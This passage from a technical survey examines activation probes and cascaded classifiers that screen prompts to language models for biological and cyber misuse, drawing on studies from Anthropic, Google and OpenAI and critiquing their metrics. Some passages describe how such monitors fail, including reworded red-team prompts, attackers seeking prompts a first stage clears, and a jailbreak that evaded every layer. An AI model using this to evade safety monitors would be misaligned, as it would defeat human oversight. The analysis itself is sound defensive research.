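| Score with that term | 2.3 | −0.3, not computed |
| Probability of harm | 0.91 | 0.43, not computed |
| Action | stop and flag | – |

The extra term turns an unclear result for prompt A into a confident one. For prompt B, the classifier stops after the linear probe, although the next term would have made the result unclear. If B is harmful, the classifier misses it.

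### Results on harmful prompts

Oldfield and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of four language models and tested them on WildGuardMix. The table gives F1 as a percentage, averaged over five training runs. The neural probe is a small network with about as many parameters as the polynomial.

| Guarded model | Linear probe | Neural probe | Full polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
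| Qwen3 30B | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

The full polynomial beats the linear probe by between 0.04 and 1.35 points. Choosing a better layer can help about as much. At Gemma's layer 40, the linear probe scored 86.9 and the polynomial 88.5, but moving the linear probe to layer 32 raised its score to 88.0 with no extra computation. For Llama, the polynomial's lead shrank from 1.2 points at layer 16 to 0.2 at layer 12, where both did better.

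The extra terms help more with particular kinds of harm. On Gemma, they raised accuracy by almost 10 points for prompts about individuals' private information and prompts about stereotypes and discrimination. On ToxicChat, which was not used in training, the false-positive rate fell from 12.5% for the linear probe to 8.0% for the full polynomial, or roughly 210 fewer false alarms among some 4,700 benign prompts, while recall rose from 78.7% to 82.2%. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, however, both classifiers flagged about 32% of benign texts. Oldfield and colleagues attribute much of this to different definitions of harm in the training and test data.

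With early exits, the polynomial often matched its full accuracy while using "only slightly more net parameters than the linear probe". Oldfield and colleagues graph these results for each of the four models but don't give exact average parameter counts. On Gemma, the linear probe has 5,377 parameters and the full polynomial has 1,381,889, about 257 times as many. If 1.6% of prompts need the second-degree term, the average number of parameters used per prompt is double the linear probe's. If 5% need all the terms, the average is about 74,000, which is 14 times the linear probe's count and about 5% of the full polynomial's.

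The exit threshold may also behave differently on new data. The polynomials' F1 was between 97 and 98.4 on validation prompts, which came from the same collection as the training prompts, but fell to between 84 and 89 on the test set. The published counts of how many prompts reach each term are for the easier validation prompts. Adding terms did not always improve the results, so the assumption behind Jazbec and colleagues' error limit can fail here too.

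### What is saved when the probe costs almost nothing

Evaluating the full polynomial once takes about 1.4 million multiplications. Gemma uses about 27 billion for each token it reads, so for a prompt of 100 tokens the full polynomial adds about one part in two million to the computation, and early exits can save at most that. Before the first exit, the classifier must average every prompt's activations over its tokens. For 100 tokens, this takes about 540,000 additions, a hundred times the work of the linear probe.

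Even if the full polynomial scored every token separately, it would add only about 0.005% to Gemma's computation, and an operator would have to run about 200 such classifiers on every token to add 1%. Stopping early could matter for a service that runs hundreds of probes, or on a device with very little computing power.

The time saving is also doubtful. Oldfield and colleagues mostly measure computation by parameter count, and they timed classifiers run to a fixed number of terms rather than the cascade itself. As with BranchyNet, a batch takes as long as its slowest prompt. For most services it would be simpler to compute all five terms every time, which also avoids the misses caused by a confident linear probe.

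## Reusing the guarded model's own computation

The polynomial classifier needs little extra compute because it reads activations that the guarded model has already computed. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how far this reuse can replace a separate guard model. They trained detectors for requests about biological weapons on the Claude 3 Sonnet family of models. By the study's rough compute estimates, a linear probe did about as well as a separate classifier that needs 20 times as much compute. A retrained copy of the guarded model's last layer matched a separate classifier that needs six times as much compute as the copy.

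All the detectors in the study take only the prompt as input. A prompt classifier receives the same text as the guarded model, so the two can share computation. Prompts account for most of the tokens a service processes.

### Why reading activations is nearly free

A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition for each activation it reads. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, assuming 46 layers of 4,096 activations. The model actually has 62 layers of 5,376, which raises the figure to about 667,000. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 12,000 times as many.

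However, serving a model involves more than arithmetic. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured how a probe affected the speed of a large language model called Beam. The probe had about 350,000 parameters and scored every token before the user received it. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe on one of Beam's own four GPUs, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth GPU reduced the drop in output to 0.6%, but output per GPU then fell by about a fifth.

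### From token scores to one verdict

The guarded model produces a list of activations hₜ for each of a prompt's T tokens, and the probe has to turn these lists into a single score. Cunningham and colleagues tried three methods. In the formulas below, which omit the constant b, σ converts a linear score to a probability.

The mean probe averages the activations first:

score = σ(w · (h₁ + … + h_T)/T)

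This is the same as averaging the tokens' linear scores and converting the result to a probability.

The moving-average probe uses weights trained in the same way but scores each token separately, then keeps a running average m:

sₜ = σ(w·hₜ)

mₜ = α·sₜ + (1 − α)·mₜ₋₁, with m₀ = 0

The prompt's score is the highest value of mₜ. The study used α = 0.5, which gives each new token as much weight as all the earlier ones combined.

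An invented prompt of ten tokens, three of them harmful, shows the difference.

| Token | 1 to 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score w·hₜ | −4 each | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| Probability sₜ | 0.02 each | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Moving average mₜ | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

The moving-average probe gives this prompt a score of 0.86. The mean probe gives it 0.17, because the mean of the linear scores is −1.6. If the same three tokens appeared in a 1,000-token prompt, the mean probe's score would drop to 0.02, the same as for a harmless prompt, while the moving average would still peak at 0.86.

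The last four tokens carry 94% of the weight in the moving average, and a single token with a misleading score near 1 can push the average to about 0.5. Long harmless prompts also give it more chances to reach a high value by accident. It is very easy to run, though. *Constitutional Classifiers++* points out that the system has to store only one number between tokens, while an average over a fixed window would require a record of the recent scores.

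The suffix probe adds an instruction to the end of the prompt, asking whether the text contains harmful biological information. It then reads only the activations at the final token:

score = σ(w·h_T)

The model can draw on all the earlier tokens when it computes these activations, and the instruction encourages it to gather the information relevant to the verdict in them. Tillman and Mossing (2025) studied the same idea at OpenAI under the name "prompted probing" in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*.

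An instruction appended to the input may improve a probe's accuracy even if it doesn't describe the danger. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested suffixes on three open models, using attack collections absent from the probes' training data. A 29-token suffix that asked the model to label the input "malicious" or "benign" raised AUROC by an average of 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" or "B" did about as well, with gains of 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points. The meaningful labels had an advantage mainly at a strict false-positive rate of 1%.

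Unlike the other two probes, a suffix probe makes the guarded model process extra tokens. A 29-token suffix adds about 3% to a prompt of 1,000 tokens. The instruction in Anthropic's study is about 90 words long, so it adds several times as many tokens. David and Fomin process the suffix on a temporary branch of the model's stored intermediate results and then discard the branch, so the suffix doesn't change the reply to the user.

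### Retraining the last layer

A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations it receives. To give the detector more capacity, Cunningham and colleagues copied the guarded model's last layer and trained the copy to classify prompts. The earlier layers are unchanged and process the prompt once. Their output goes to both the original last layer, which the guarded model needs for its reply, and the retrained copy, which processes an added instruction and predicts "harmful" or "not" as the next word.

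Training the guarded model itself to give a verdict would avoid the extra layer, but it could change the model's other behavior and make the detector harder to update. If the detector is a separate copy, engineers can replace it without changing the model that answers users.

In the layer-by-layer studies described earlier, a middle layer was often the best place to read a safety label. But probes on Claude 3 Sonnet stayed accurate through the last layer, which suggested that retraining only the end of the model might be enough. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement over retraining one, and any differences were within the variation between training runs.

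### Data and metric

The training set had about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about making biological weapons and half harmless. Claude 3.5 models wrote all of them from a description of permitted and forbidden content, and the researchers then varied the prompts' language and format.

About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were variations on a fixed set of dangerous biology questions, some altered in ways that did not occur in training. The other 2,500 came from people Anthropic had invited to attack its earlier classifiers, and each had drawn a harmful reply from the model. The harmless test prompts included OR-Bench, which contains many safe requests that sound dangerous, so false-positive rates on this test should be much higher than on ordinary traffic.

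The main metric is an AUROC over logarithmically spaced false-positive rates. An ordinary AUROC averages recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1, so rates below 1% get only a hundredth of the weight. But a service that blocked even 1% of its harmless requests would annoy many users. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged recall only over false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, spaced so that 0.1% to 1% counts as much as 1% to 10%.

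Suppose a detector catches half of all harmful requests at any false-positive rate below 1%, and all of them at higher rates. Its ordinary AUROC is 0.995, which looks nearly perfect, but it scores 0.75 out of 1 on the logarithmic scale. Recall at one chosen false-positive rate would also reveal the weakness, but Cunningham and colleagues found that measure too noisy.

### How the detectors compared

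The table gives each detector's extra compute as a percentage of the guarded model's. The separate classifiers, which came from four smaller models in the same family, add 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25%.

| Detector | Extra compute | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Worse than the 0.6% classifier |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
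| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About equal to the 25% classifier |

The compute figures for the mean probe, the moving-average probe and the retrained layer are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the models' architecture confidential. The 4.25% looks like 3% for the suffix plus 1.25% for the layer, which would be one layer out of 80. For a linear probe, 0.1% is more than the operation counts above imply, but not more than Alfano and colleagues measured in a working service.

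The moving-average probe offers the best trade-off here because it detected harmful prompts about as well as the suffix probe with a thirtieth of the compute, and it does not delay the reply. The suffix probe and the retrained layer can add a delay because the guarded model has to process the instruction. Small separate classifiers can run in parallel with the guarded model, so they need not delay the reply either.

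Validation loss, the error on data like the training set, understated how well the retrained layer performed. The layer's loss was about as high as that of much smaller classifiers, but it did far better on the test prompts. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a detector built on a large model performs better on unfamiliar prompts, even when it fits familiar ones less closely.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, provide broader evidence that a larger guarded model makes a better probe. They trained probes on 20 models and found that the error E, defined as 1 − AUROC, follows a power law when there are enough labels:

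E = A·N^(−α)

Here N is the guarded model's size in billions of parameters, and A and α are constants that depend on the task, the model family and the type of probe. For probes trained to tell true statements from false ones on Qwen2.5 models, α was 0.22, so each doubling in model size cut the error by about 14%. The error fell from 0.18 for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.056 for the largest (72 billion). The probe on the largest model needed 240 labels to get halfway from chance to its lowest error, while the probe on the smallest needed 8,200. A company with a very large model can therefore get a good probe from it with little extra work, while a small separate classifier relies on a weaker model's representation of the text.

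The comparison with separate classifiers may still overstate the advantage of the reuse methods. Anthropic trained its smaller models on less data, in proportion to their size, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that more data, or training on a larger model's outputs, could make small classifiers more competitive.

More elaborate probes have since performed better in comparisons with language models. Alfano and colleagues replaced the fixed moving average with a small recurrent network, which learns what to remember from earlier tokens. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, their probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in long agent sessions involving cybersecurity. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model prompted to do the same job, caught 72.7%. The test favors the probe because it was trained on labels produced by the same process as the test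 labels. On isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models were more accurate than the probe at low false-positive rates.

### Adding a strong second stage

Cunningham and colleagues also used the low-compute detectors as the first stage of a cascade. The second stage was a classifier trained from the largest model in the family, so it needed about as much compute as the guarded model. The first stage cleared every prompt that scored below its threshold, and the second stage alone judged the rest. The compute estimates use the earlier formula, C1 + e·C2, with the escalation rate e measured on harmless prompts only.

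With the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as its first stage, the cascade used less than a tenth of the large classifier's compute and lost little accuracy. Both worked better as first stages than the small separate classifiers. The retrained layer was generally more accurate than the probe, but the probe was better when the total had to stay below 5% of the guarded model's compute, because it leaves more compute for escalation. With C2 at 100% of the guarded model's compute and a total of 5%, the formula allows the cascade to escalate 4.9% of harmless prompts with the probe, but only 0.75% with the retrained layer, which itself uses 4.25%.

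The tenfold saving is relative to a classifier that would roughly double the cost of the service. A cascade at 10% still uses more than twice as much compute as the retrained layer, which came close to the large classifier's accuracy on its own. Kramár and colleagues say the cascade doesn't use significantly more compute than the probe, but even at 5% it uses 50 times as much. The total would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because fewer harmless prompts would sound dangerous enough to escalate.

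### Why a weak filter sometimes helped

At some thresholds, the cascade was slightly more accurate than the large classifier alone. This is possible because a first stage can remove false alarms, and the metric is higher when recall is higher at the same false-positive rate. The cascade's recall still cannot exceed that of its first stage.

Suppose the large classifier flags 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 of 100,000 harmless ones. A first stage with a low threshold clears 9 of those 900 harmful prompts and 400 of those 1,000 harmless ones. The cascade then catches 891 harmful prompts with 600 false alarms. The operator can lower the large classifier's threshold until false alarms return to 1,000. If this catches more than nine additional harmful prompts, the cascade catches more than the large classifier alone at the same false-positive rate.

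This works only if the two stages make different mistakes. If the first stage also flagged those 1,000 harmless prompts, it would escalate them all and remove no false alarms. Probes seem well suited to the first stage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that, on attempted attacks, a probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores had with each other. The 2025 cascade used the probe's score only to decide what to escalate, but Anthropic's later production system also uses it in the final verdict.

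The gain may disappear when someone is trying to get past the filter. An attacker looks for harmful prompts that the first stage clears, rather than sending a typical sample, and the second stage never receives those prompts.

No attack in the study targeted these classifiers. The people who wrote the 2,500 test prompts were attacking Claude 3.5 models behind other defenses and had no access to the probes or retrained layers. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes could do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are part of the model the attacker is trying to manipulate.

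### Probes for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) independently tested similar cascades in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They used probes to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as those asking for medical advice. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations, using activations from a single layer of Llama-3.3-70B, and tested them on six other datasets.

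The mean probe, the weakest in Anthropic's tests, was among the best in McKenzie and colleagues' tests. They think this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, whereas a dangerous request can be a short passage in a long prompt. Their preferred probe used attention to learn how much weight to give each token. Its mean AUROC was above 0.91, comparable to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, it detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. Training on examples from the intended setting helped considerably, and as few as 32 gave a clear improvement.

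In the cascade, the probe scored every conversation and passed on the k% with scores closest to the median. The system then averaged the two scores:

final score = ½ (probe score + language model score)

When the second stage was a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, escalating 40% of conversations to it matched the accuracy of running it on all of them, with 2.5 times less compute. A 1-billion-parameter second stage improved the combined result even though it was less accurate than the probe, which is more evidence that the two kinds of detector make different mistakes. No cascade beat running the strongest second stage, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, on every conversation.

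The routing rule would need to change for rare harms. Half of the conversations in each test set were high-stakes, so the median score fell between the two classes, where the probe was least certain. If only one request in a thousand is harmful, the median request is an ordinary harmless one. The rule would then send typical harmless traffic to the language model and could leave the most suspicious requests to the probe alone.

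## Probes backed by a language model in Google's Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues built a cascade to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's mid-sized model at the time. A probe decides the clear cases and escalates requests that score near its decision threshold, rather than near the median, to a language model. With Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower measured error than Flash alone, though the difference was within the margin of error, and it ran at a small fraction of the cost. Much of the study deals with the failure of existing probes to detect most attacks in very long prompts.

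### Why long prompts defeat older probes

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes almost entirely on short prompts, using activations from the model's middle layer. The tests included prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, mostly software code. A 100-token request is about 1/9,000 of such a prompt, so it barely changes an average over all the tokens. The mean linear probe missed 99.1% of the long attacks.

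An attention probe learns which tokens matter. A small neural network first converts each token's activations into a shorter list yⱼ. The probe then computes two numbers for each token, using learned lists of weights q and v:

aⱼ = q·yⱼ (how much the token should count)

uⱼ = v·yⱼ (how harmful it looks)

The score is a weighted average of the second number:

score = Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)·uⱼ / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

One pair of q and v is called a head, and the probe adds up the results of several heads. It does not need to store earlier tokens, because it can update the average A as each token arrives:

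A ← A + β(u − A), with β = exp(a)/Z

Here a and u belong to the new token, and Z is the sum of exp(aⱼ) so far, including that token. The update has the same form as Anthropic's moving average, but β depends on the token instead of staying at 0.5. β also shrinks as the prompt gets longer, because Z keeps growing. Hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens can therefore outweigh a few that the probe scores highly, and the attention probe missed 87.9% of the long attacks. According to one passage in the study, attention probes flag too many long prompts, but in the study's results this probe flagged no ordinary long prompts.

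A MultiMax probe takes the highest value in the prompt instead of an average:

score = maxⱼ uⱼ

Ordinary tokens can't dilute this score, but a single misleading token can raise it. As a compromise, the rolling-mean probe computes an attention-weighted average for every run of 10 consecutive tokens and uses the highest one.

An invented example with one head shows the difference. Ten adjacent harmful tokens have u = 3 and a = 6, and ordinary tokens have u = −2 and a = 0. The last column is for a harmless prompt in which one stray token has u = 3 and a = 0. A score above 0 classifies the prompt as harmful.

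| Probe | Attack, 15 tokens | Attack, 1,000 tokens | Attack, 1,000,000 tokens | Harmless, 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.3 | −1.95 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Attention | 3.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| MultiMax | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Rolling mean | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | −1.5 |

The rolling-mean probe gives the right answer in all four cases because the stray token's neighbors pull its average down. It would still raise a false alarm if the stray token also had a high value of a.

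### Results on attacks and ordinary traffic

Kramár and colleagues compared the probes with three Gemini models prompted to detect cyber misuse. They trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on validation data. The table shows the share of attacks missed in three tests, the share of long ordinary prompts flagged, and the weighted error, which combines results from nine tests into one score. The red-team prompts are harmful requests that a language model reworded to get past a filter.

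| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Red-team prompts missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 20.9% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Rolling mean, scored with MultiMax | 1.7% | 1.9% | 22.0% | 23.0% | 2.50% |
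| AlphaEvolve's probe | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
| Rolling mean (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 27.4% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Mean linear | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 8.63% |

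The moving-average probe missed only 1.7% of attacks in long prompts, but it flagged 13.6% of long ordinary prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security. The MultiMax probe had a similar problem with false alarms, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82% of long ordinary prompts. The rolling-mean probe missed 3.0% of attacks and flagged only 1.2% of ordinary prompts. Judging by the percentages, the test appears to have included 231 long attacks, in which case the rolling-mean probe missed seven and Flash missed 14.

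Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling-mean probe for their cascade. Scoring the same kind of probe with MultiMax gave a lower error, but the result varied much more between training runs. The leading probes are hard to rank. When the researchers simulated repeating the whole training and selection process, the selected probe beat AlphaEvolve's 51% of the time.

AlphaEvolve is a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at MultiMax-like solutions on its own. Kramár and colleagues present the resulting probe as trained only on short prompts, but the search scored candidate designs partly on long prompts. The probe's success on long prompts is therefore weaker evidence that training on short prompts is enough.

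The rolling-mean design seems to help only when the prompts it screens are much longer than those it was trained on. On public datasets where the training and test data were alike, the plain attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983, and the rolling-mean probe had 0.979. Every probe in the table except the moving average missed more than a fifth of multi-turn attacks, in which the harmful purpose emerges over several messages. This may be partly because the final training data included only 41 such conversations.

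### Training on long prompts instead

An attention probe can handle long prompts if its training data include them. The version in the table missed 1.3% of long attacks and had the lowest weighted error of any probe, but it took 22 times as much compute to train. A prompt of a million tokens produces a million lists of activations. The full training set did not fit in the memory of Google's AI chips, so the researchers had to build a system to move data in and out during training.

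A company that needs one probe might accept this expense, because it pays for training once and then runs the probe on every request. The expense is a bigger obstacle for research like this study, which trained each design 100 times and searched through thousands of other designs.

### Choosing the two thresholds

The cascade clears prompts that score at or below τ1, flags those at or above τ2, and uses the language model to classify the rest. The simplest way to set the thresholds is a symmetric band like GuardChain's, with τ1 = t − δ and τ2 = t + δ, where t is the probe's ordinary threshold.

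A symmetric band is inefficient when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose that a false flag carries a penalty of 50, a missed attack carries a penalty of 5, and the language model is always right. Just below t, the probe clears 100 prompts, including 10 attacks, for a total penalty of 50. Just above t, it flags 100 prompts, including 10 harmless ones, for a total penalty of 500. Escalating either group takes 100 calls to the language model, but escalating the group above t avoids ten times the penalty. The band should therefore extend further above t than below it.

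Kramár and colleagues instead choose τ1 and τ2 separately. They sort N labeled prompts by the probe's score and start from a policy that sends all of them to the language model. They then define two functions:

- L(k): the change in error if the probe clears the k lowest-scoring prompts
- R(k): the change in error if the probe flags the k highest-scoring prompts

If the probe decides k₁ prompts at the bottom and k₂ at the top, the total change in error is L(k₁) + R(k₂), and the system saves k₁ + k₂ calls. Because the two terms are independent, the method can repeatedly choose, from either end, the step that adds the least error per call saved. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong. Sorting takes most of the time, so the method remains fast with many prompts.

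The system can reach an average cost between those of two neighboring policies by choosing randomly between them for each prompt. Achieving the lowest error never requires this randomization. Security is another reason Kramár and colleagues prefer fixed thresholds, since attackers can exploit randomness. Their published curves use only freely chosen thresholds, so they do not show how much better these perform than a symmetric band.

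### What the cascade saved

With Flash as the second stage, the cascade had its lowest error when it escalated about 8% of prompts, and escalating more made the results worse. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. Flash was a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level, even though the cost estimate for Pro left out its reasoning tokens.

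An escalation rate of 8% and a cost one fiftieth of Flash's cannot describe the same cascade if all prompts cost the same to check. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models, so almost all of the cascade's cost comes from escalated prompts. Escalating 8% of prompts would therefore cost about one twelfth as much as running Flash on everything, and a cost of one fiftieth would mean escalating about 2%. The fiftieth may refer to the cheapest cascade that beats Flash, and the 8% to the most accurate one. Escalated prompts may also be shorter than average. An appendix gives a third figure, an escalation rate of about 3%, for the cascade labeled 8% elsewhere.

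These rates may not apply to ordinary traffic, because more than a third of the test prompts were attacks, by the study's listed counts.

The accuracy gain is also uncertain. Kramár and colleagues warn that the 95% confidence intervals overlap at most points on the cost curve, so the methods' apparent order may not be real. The probes' intervals measure how much the result would change with another 100 training runs. They leave out the uncertainty from using a limited number of test prompts, which is the only kind included in the language models' intervals. The uncertainty about the probes is therefore larger than the graphs show.

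The cascade is also likely to look good because the study picks the best escalation rate from the curve's results on the test data. That curve runs from the probe alone to Flash alone, so its lowest point can't be higher than either end, even if combining the two has no real benefit. A fair comparison would choose the escalation rate on validation data and then test only that cascade.

The introduction also says that the cascade has a lower false-negative rate than the language model alone, but the graph it cites shows weighted error, which can fall because of fewer false alarms even if misses stay the same or increase. Flash can recover only the missed attacks that score above τ1, so the cascade, like GuardChain, is vulnerable to confident errors.

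### What the weighted error conceals

The weighted error gives a weight of 50 to flags on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to flags on look-alikes, which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks. In the formula as printed, each weight applies to every test of that type separately. The published scores match a different calculation, which averages the tests of each type first:

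weighted error = (50·F + 5·M + 2·H)/57

F is the average false-positive rate on two sets of ordinary prompts, M is the average miss rate on five sets of attacks, and H is the average false-positive rate on two sets of look-alikes. For Flash, these are 0.5%, 11.5% and 16.9%, which gives 2.04%.

Because the score averages five attack tests but only two tests of ordinary traffic, one extra percentage point of false alarms on either ordinary set counts as much as 25 points of misses on one attack set. The selected probe missed 42.5% of the red-team prompts, compared with 20.7% for Flash, but the difference adds only about 0.4 points to its weighted error. The probe also missed almost twice as many multi-turn attacks, 26.3% compared with 13.5%. But it missed fewer known jailbreaks than Flash, 2.4% compared with 8.7%, and flagged fewer look-alikes.

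A few prompts can change the ranking. The set of long ordinary prompts has only 812 examples but 44% of the total weight, so four more false alarms on that set would put Flash behind Pro.

A filter that never flags anything would have a weighted error of 8.8%, because it would raise no false alarms and missed attacks count for less than a tenth of the score. The moving-average probe's 8.6% is hardly better, although in most tests it caught a larger share of the attacks than any language model did.

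Kramár and colleagues originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many. They published both sets of results. They chose the probes' thresholds separately for each set of weights, so the thresholds differ between the two columns.

| Classifier | Weighted error, misses count 5 | Weighted error, misses count 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 1.32% |
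| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.94% |
| Rolling mean, scored with MultiMax | 2.50% | 0.95% |
| Rolling mean (selected) | 2.64% | 0.88% |
| Attention | 3.53% | 0.94% |
| Mean linear | 6.18% | 1.63% |
| Never flag anything | 8.77% | 1.89% |

With the original weights, the selected probe beats every language model, but it misses 69.6% of the red-team prompts. The plain attention probe ties with Pro, but it misses 92% of long attacks. The mean linear probe does better than a filter that never flags anything, but it misses every long attack.

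In the study's own results, the rolling-mean probe scored with MultiMax gets 2.50%, which is worse than Flash and Pro and better than only Flash Lite. This contradicts the study's claim that the probe "outperforms all LLMs". The probe also falls just short of Pro under the original weights. If the weights applied to each test separately, as in the printed formula, the probe would score about 3.6%, ahead of Pro at 4.2% but still behind Flash at 3.1%. The introduction more accurately calls the best probes "comparable" to Flash and Pro.

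A high weight on false positives is still reasonable when attacks are rare, because the weights apply to rates rather than numbers of requests. At 200 attacks per million requests, one percentage point of false positives is about 10,000 requests, while ten points of misses is 20 attacks. The metric weights these equally, so one missed attack counts as much as about 500 false positives. A service with a different attack rate, or a different view of how serious each mistake is, would need other weights, which might favor another classifier.

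None of the classifiers is accurate enough to block users by itself at that attack rate. Flash flagged about 0.3% of short ordinary prompts, which would be 3,000 false flags per million requests, or 15 for every attack. The selected probe flagged 0.7%.

### What Google deployed

The study's findings informed the misuse probes that Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say that these probes detect cyberattack requests, but do not say which design or thresholds Google chose, or whether a language model reviews uncertain cases. The reported accuracy is for the research probes and may not apply to the deployed ones. The study also tested the probes only on prompts, not on the model's replies.

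Google appears to have kept using probes in Gemini 4 Argon, released in autumn 2026. According to Future AGI's *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)* (2026), Argon has three layers of runtime protection against cyber and biological misuse. Smaller models screen requests and the surrounding conversation, activation probes look for signs of dangerous knowledge inside the model, and a monitor can stop an agent partway through its work. Future AGI sells guardrails for Gemini applications, so it has more reason to point out gaps in Google's protections than to invent extra layers.

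Screening the conversation could help with multi-turn attacks, where the research probes were weak. As quoted by Future AGI, Google's safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), also lists disguised requests among the targets of these layers. Such requests resemble the red-team prompts that the selected probe often missed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) evaluates the safeguards' coverage separately from their resistance to attack, so a good result on one test can't hide a poor result on the other, as it can with the weighted error.

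## A topic filter followed by a reasoning model at OpenAI

OpenAI's safeguard against biological weapons first uses a fast classifier to decide only whether a piece of text concerns biology. This is an easier task than detecting harmful requests, as Google's probes do. Text about biology then goes to a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives a recall of 96% for the topic classifier and 84% for the reasoning model. The two figures come from different tests of different tasks, so they support only a rough estimate of how much harmful content the whole system catches.

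### How the two stages divide the work

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, can browse the web and run code. It was the first release that OpenAI treated as highly capable in biology and chemistry under its rules for severe risks. OpenAI added the safeguard as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The model is also trained to refuse requests for such help.

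The system checks all of the product's traffic at several points in each turn, including user messages, calls to external tools and the final reply. The topic classifier clears anything that it does not recognize as biology. The reasoning model, which OpenAI calls the reasoning monitor, assigns the rest to a category of biological threat, if any applies, and so determines whether the user may see it. The main categories are:

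- weaponization: help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use
- high-risk dual use: substantial help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, even for vaccine research
- low-risk dual use: general scientific explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work

Only the reasoning monitor can block content. Separately, automated systems and human reviewers scan conversations for users trying to create a biological threat. OpenAI bans these users and may report extreme cases to the police.

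Bans matter because OpenAI expects serious misuse to take weeks or months of persistent questions. If the system caught 80% of harmful messages and its misses were independent, a user who sent five harmful messages would get all of them through only about three times in 10,000. But wording that gets past a filter once is likely to work again, so the real chance is higher.

### What the tests measured

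| | Topic classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Separate biology from everything else | Separate weaponization and high-risk help from other biology |
| Test set | Sample representing ordinary traffic | Deliberately difficult biology content |
| Labels | Synthetic | Assigned by biology experts |
| Recall | 0.960 | 0.838 |
| Precision | 0.737 | 0.647 |
| F1 | 0.834 | 0.730 |

OpenAI chose the topic classifier's threshold for a recall of at least 95%. The "synthetic" labels presumably come from a model, so the 96% would measure agreement with that model rather than with human experts.

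The reasoning monitor's test includes jailbreaks that an earlier version missed and cases on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual use, so the monitor's recall on more typical harmful content is probably higher. Its precision could be lower on ordinary traffic than on the test, because harmful content is much rarer there.

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI reused both models and republished the same results without further testing. In tests before the release, the monitor would have blocked nearly all of a sample of successful jailbreaks, but the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that evaded every layer.

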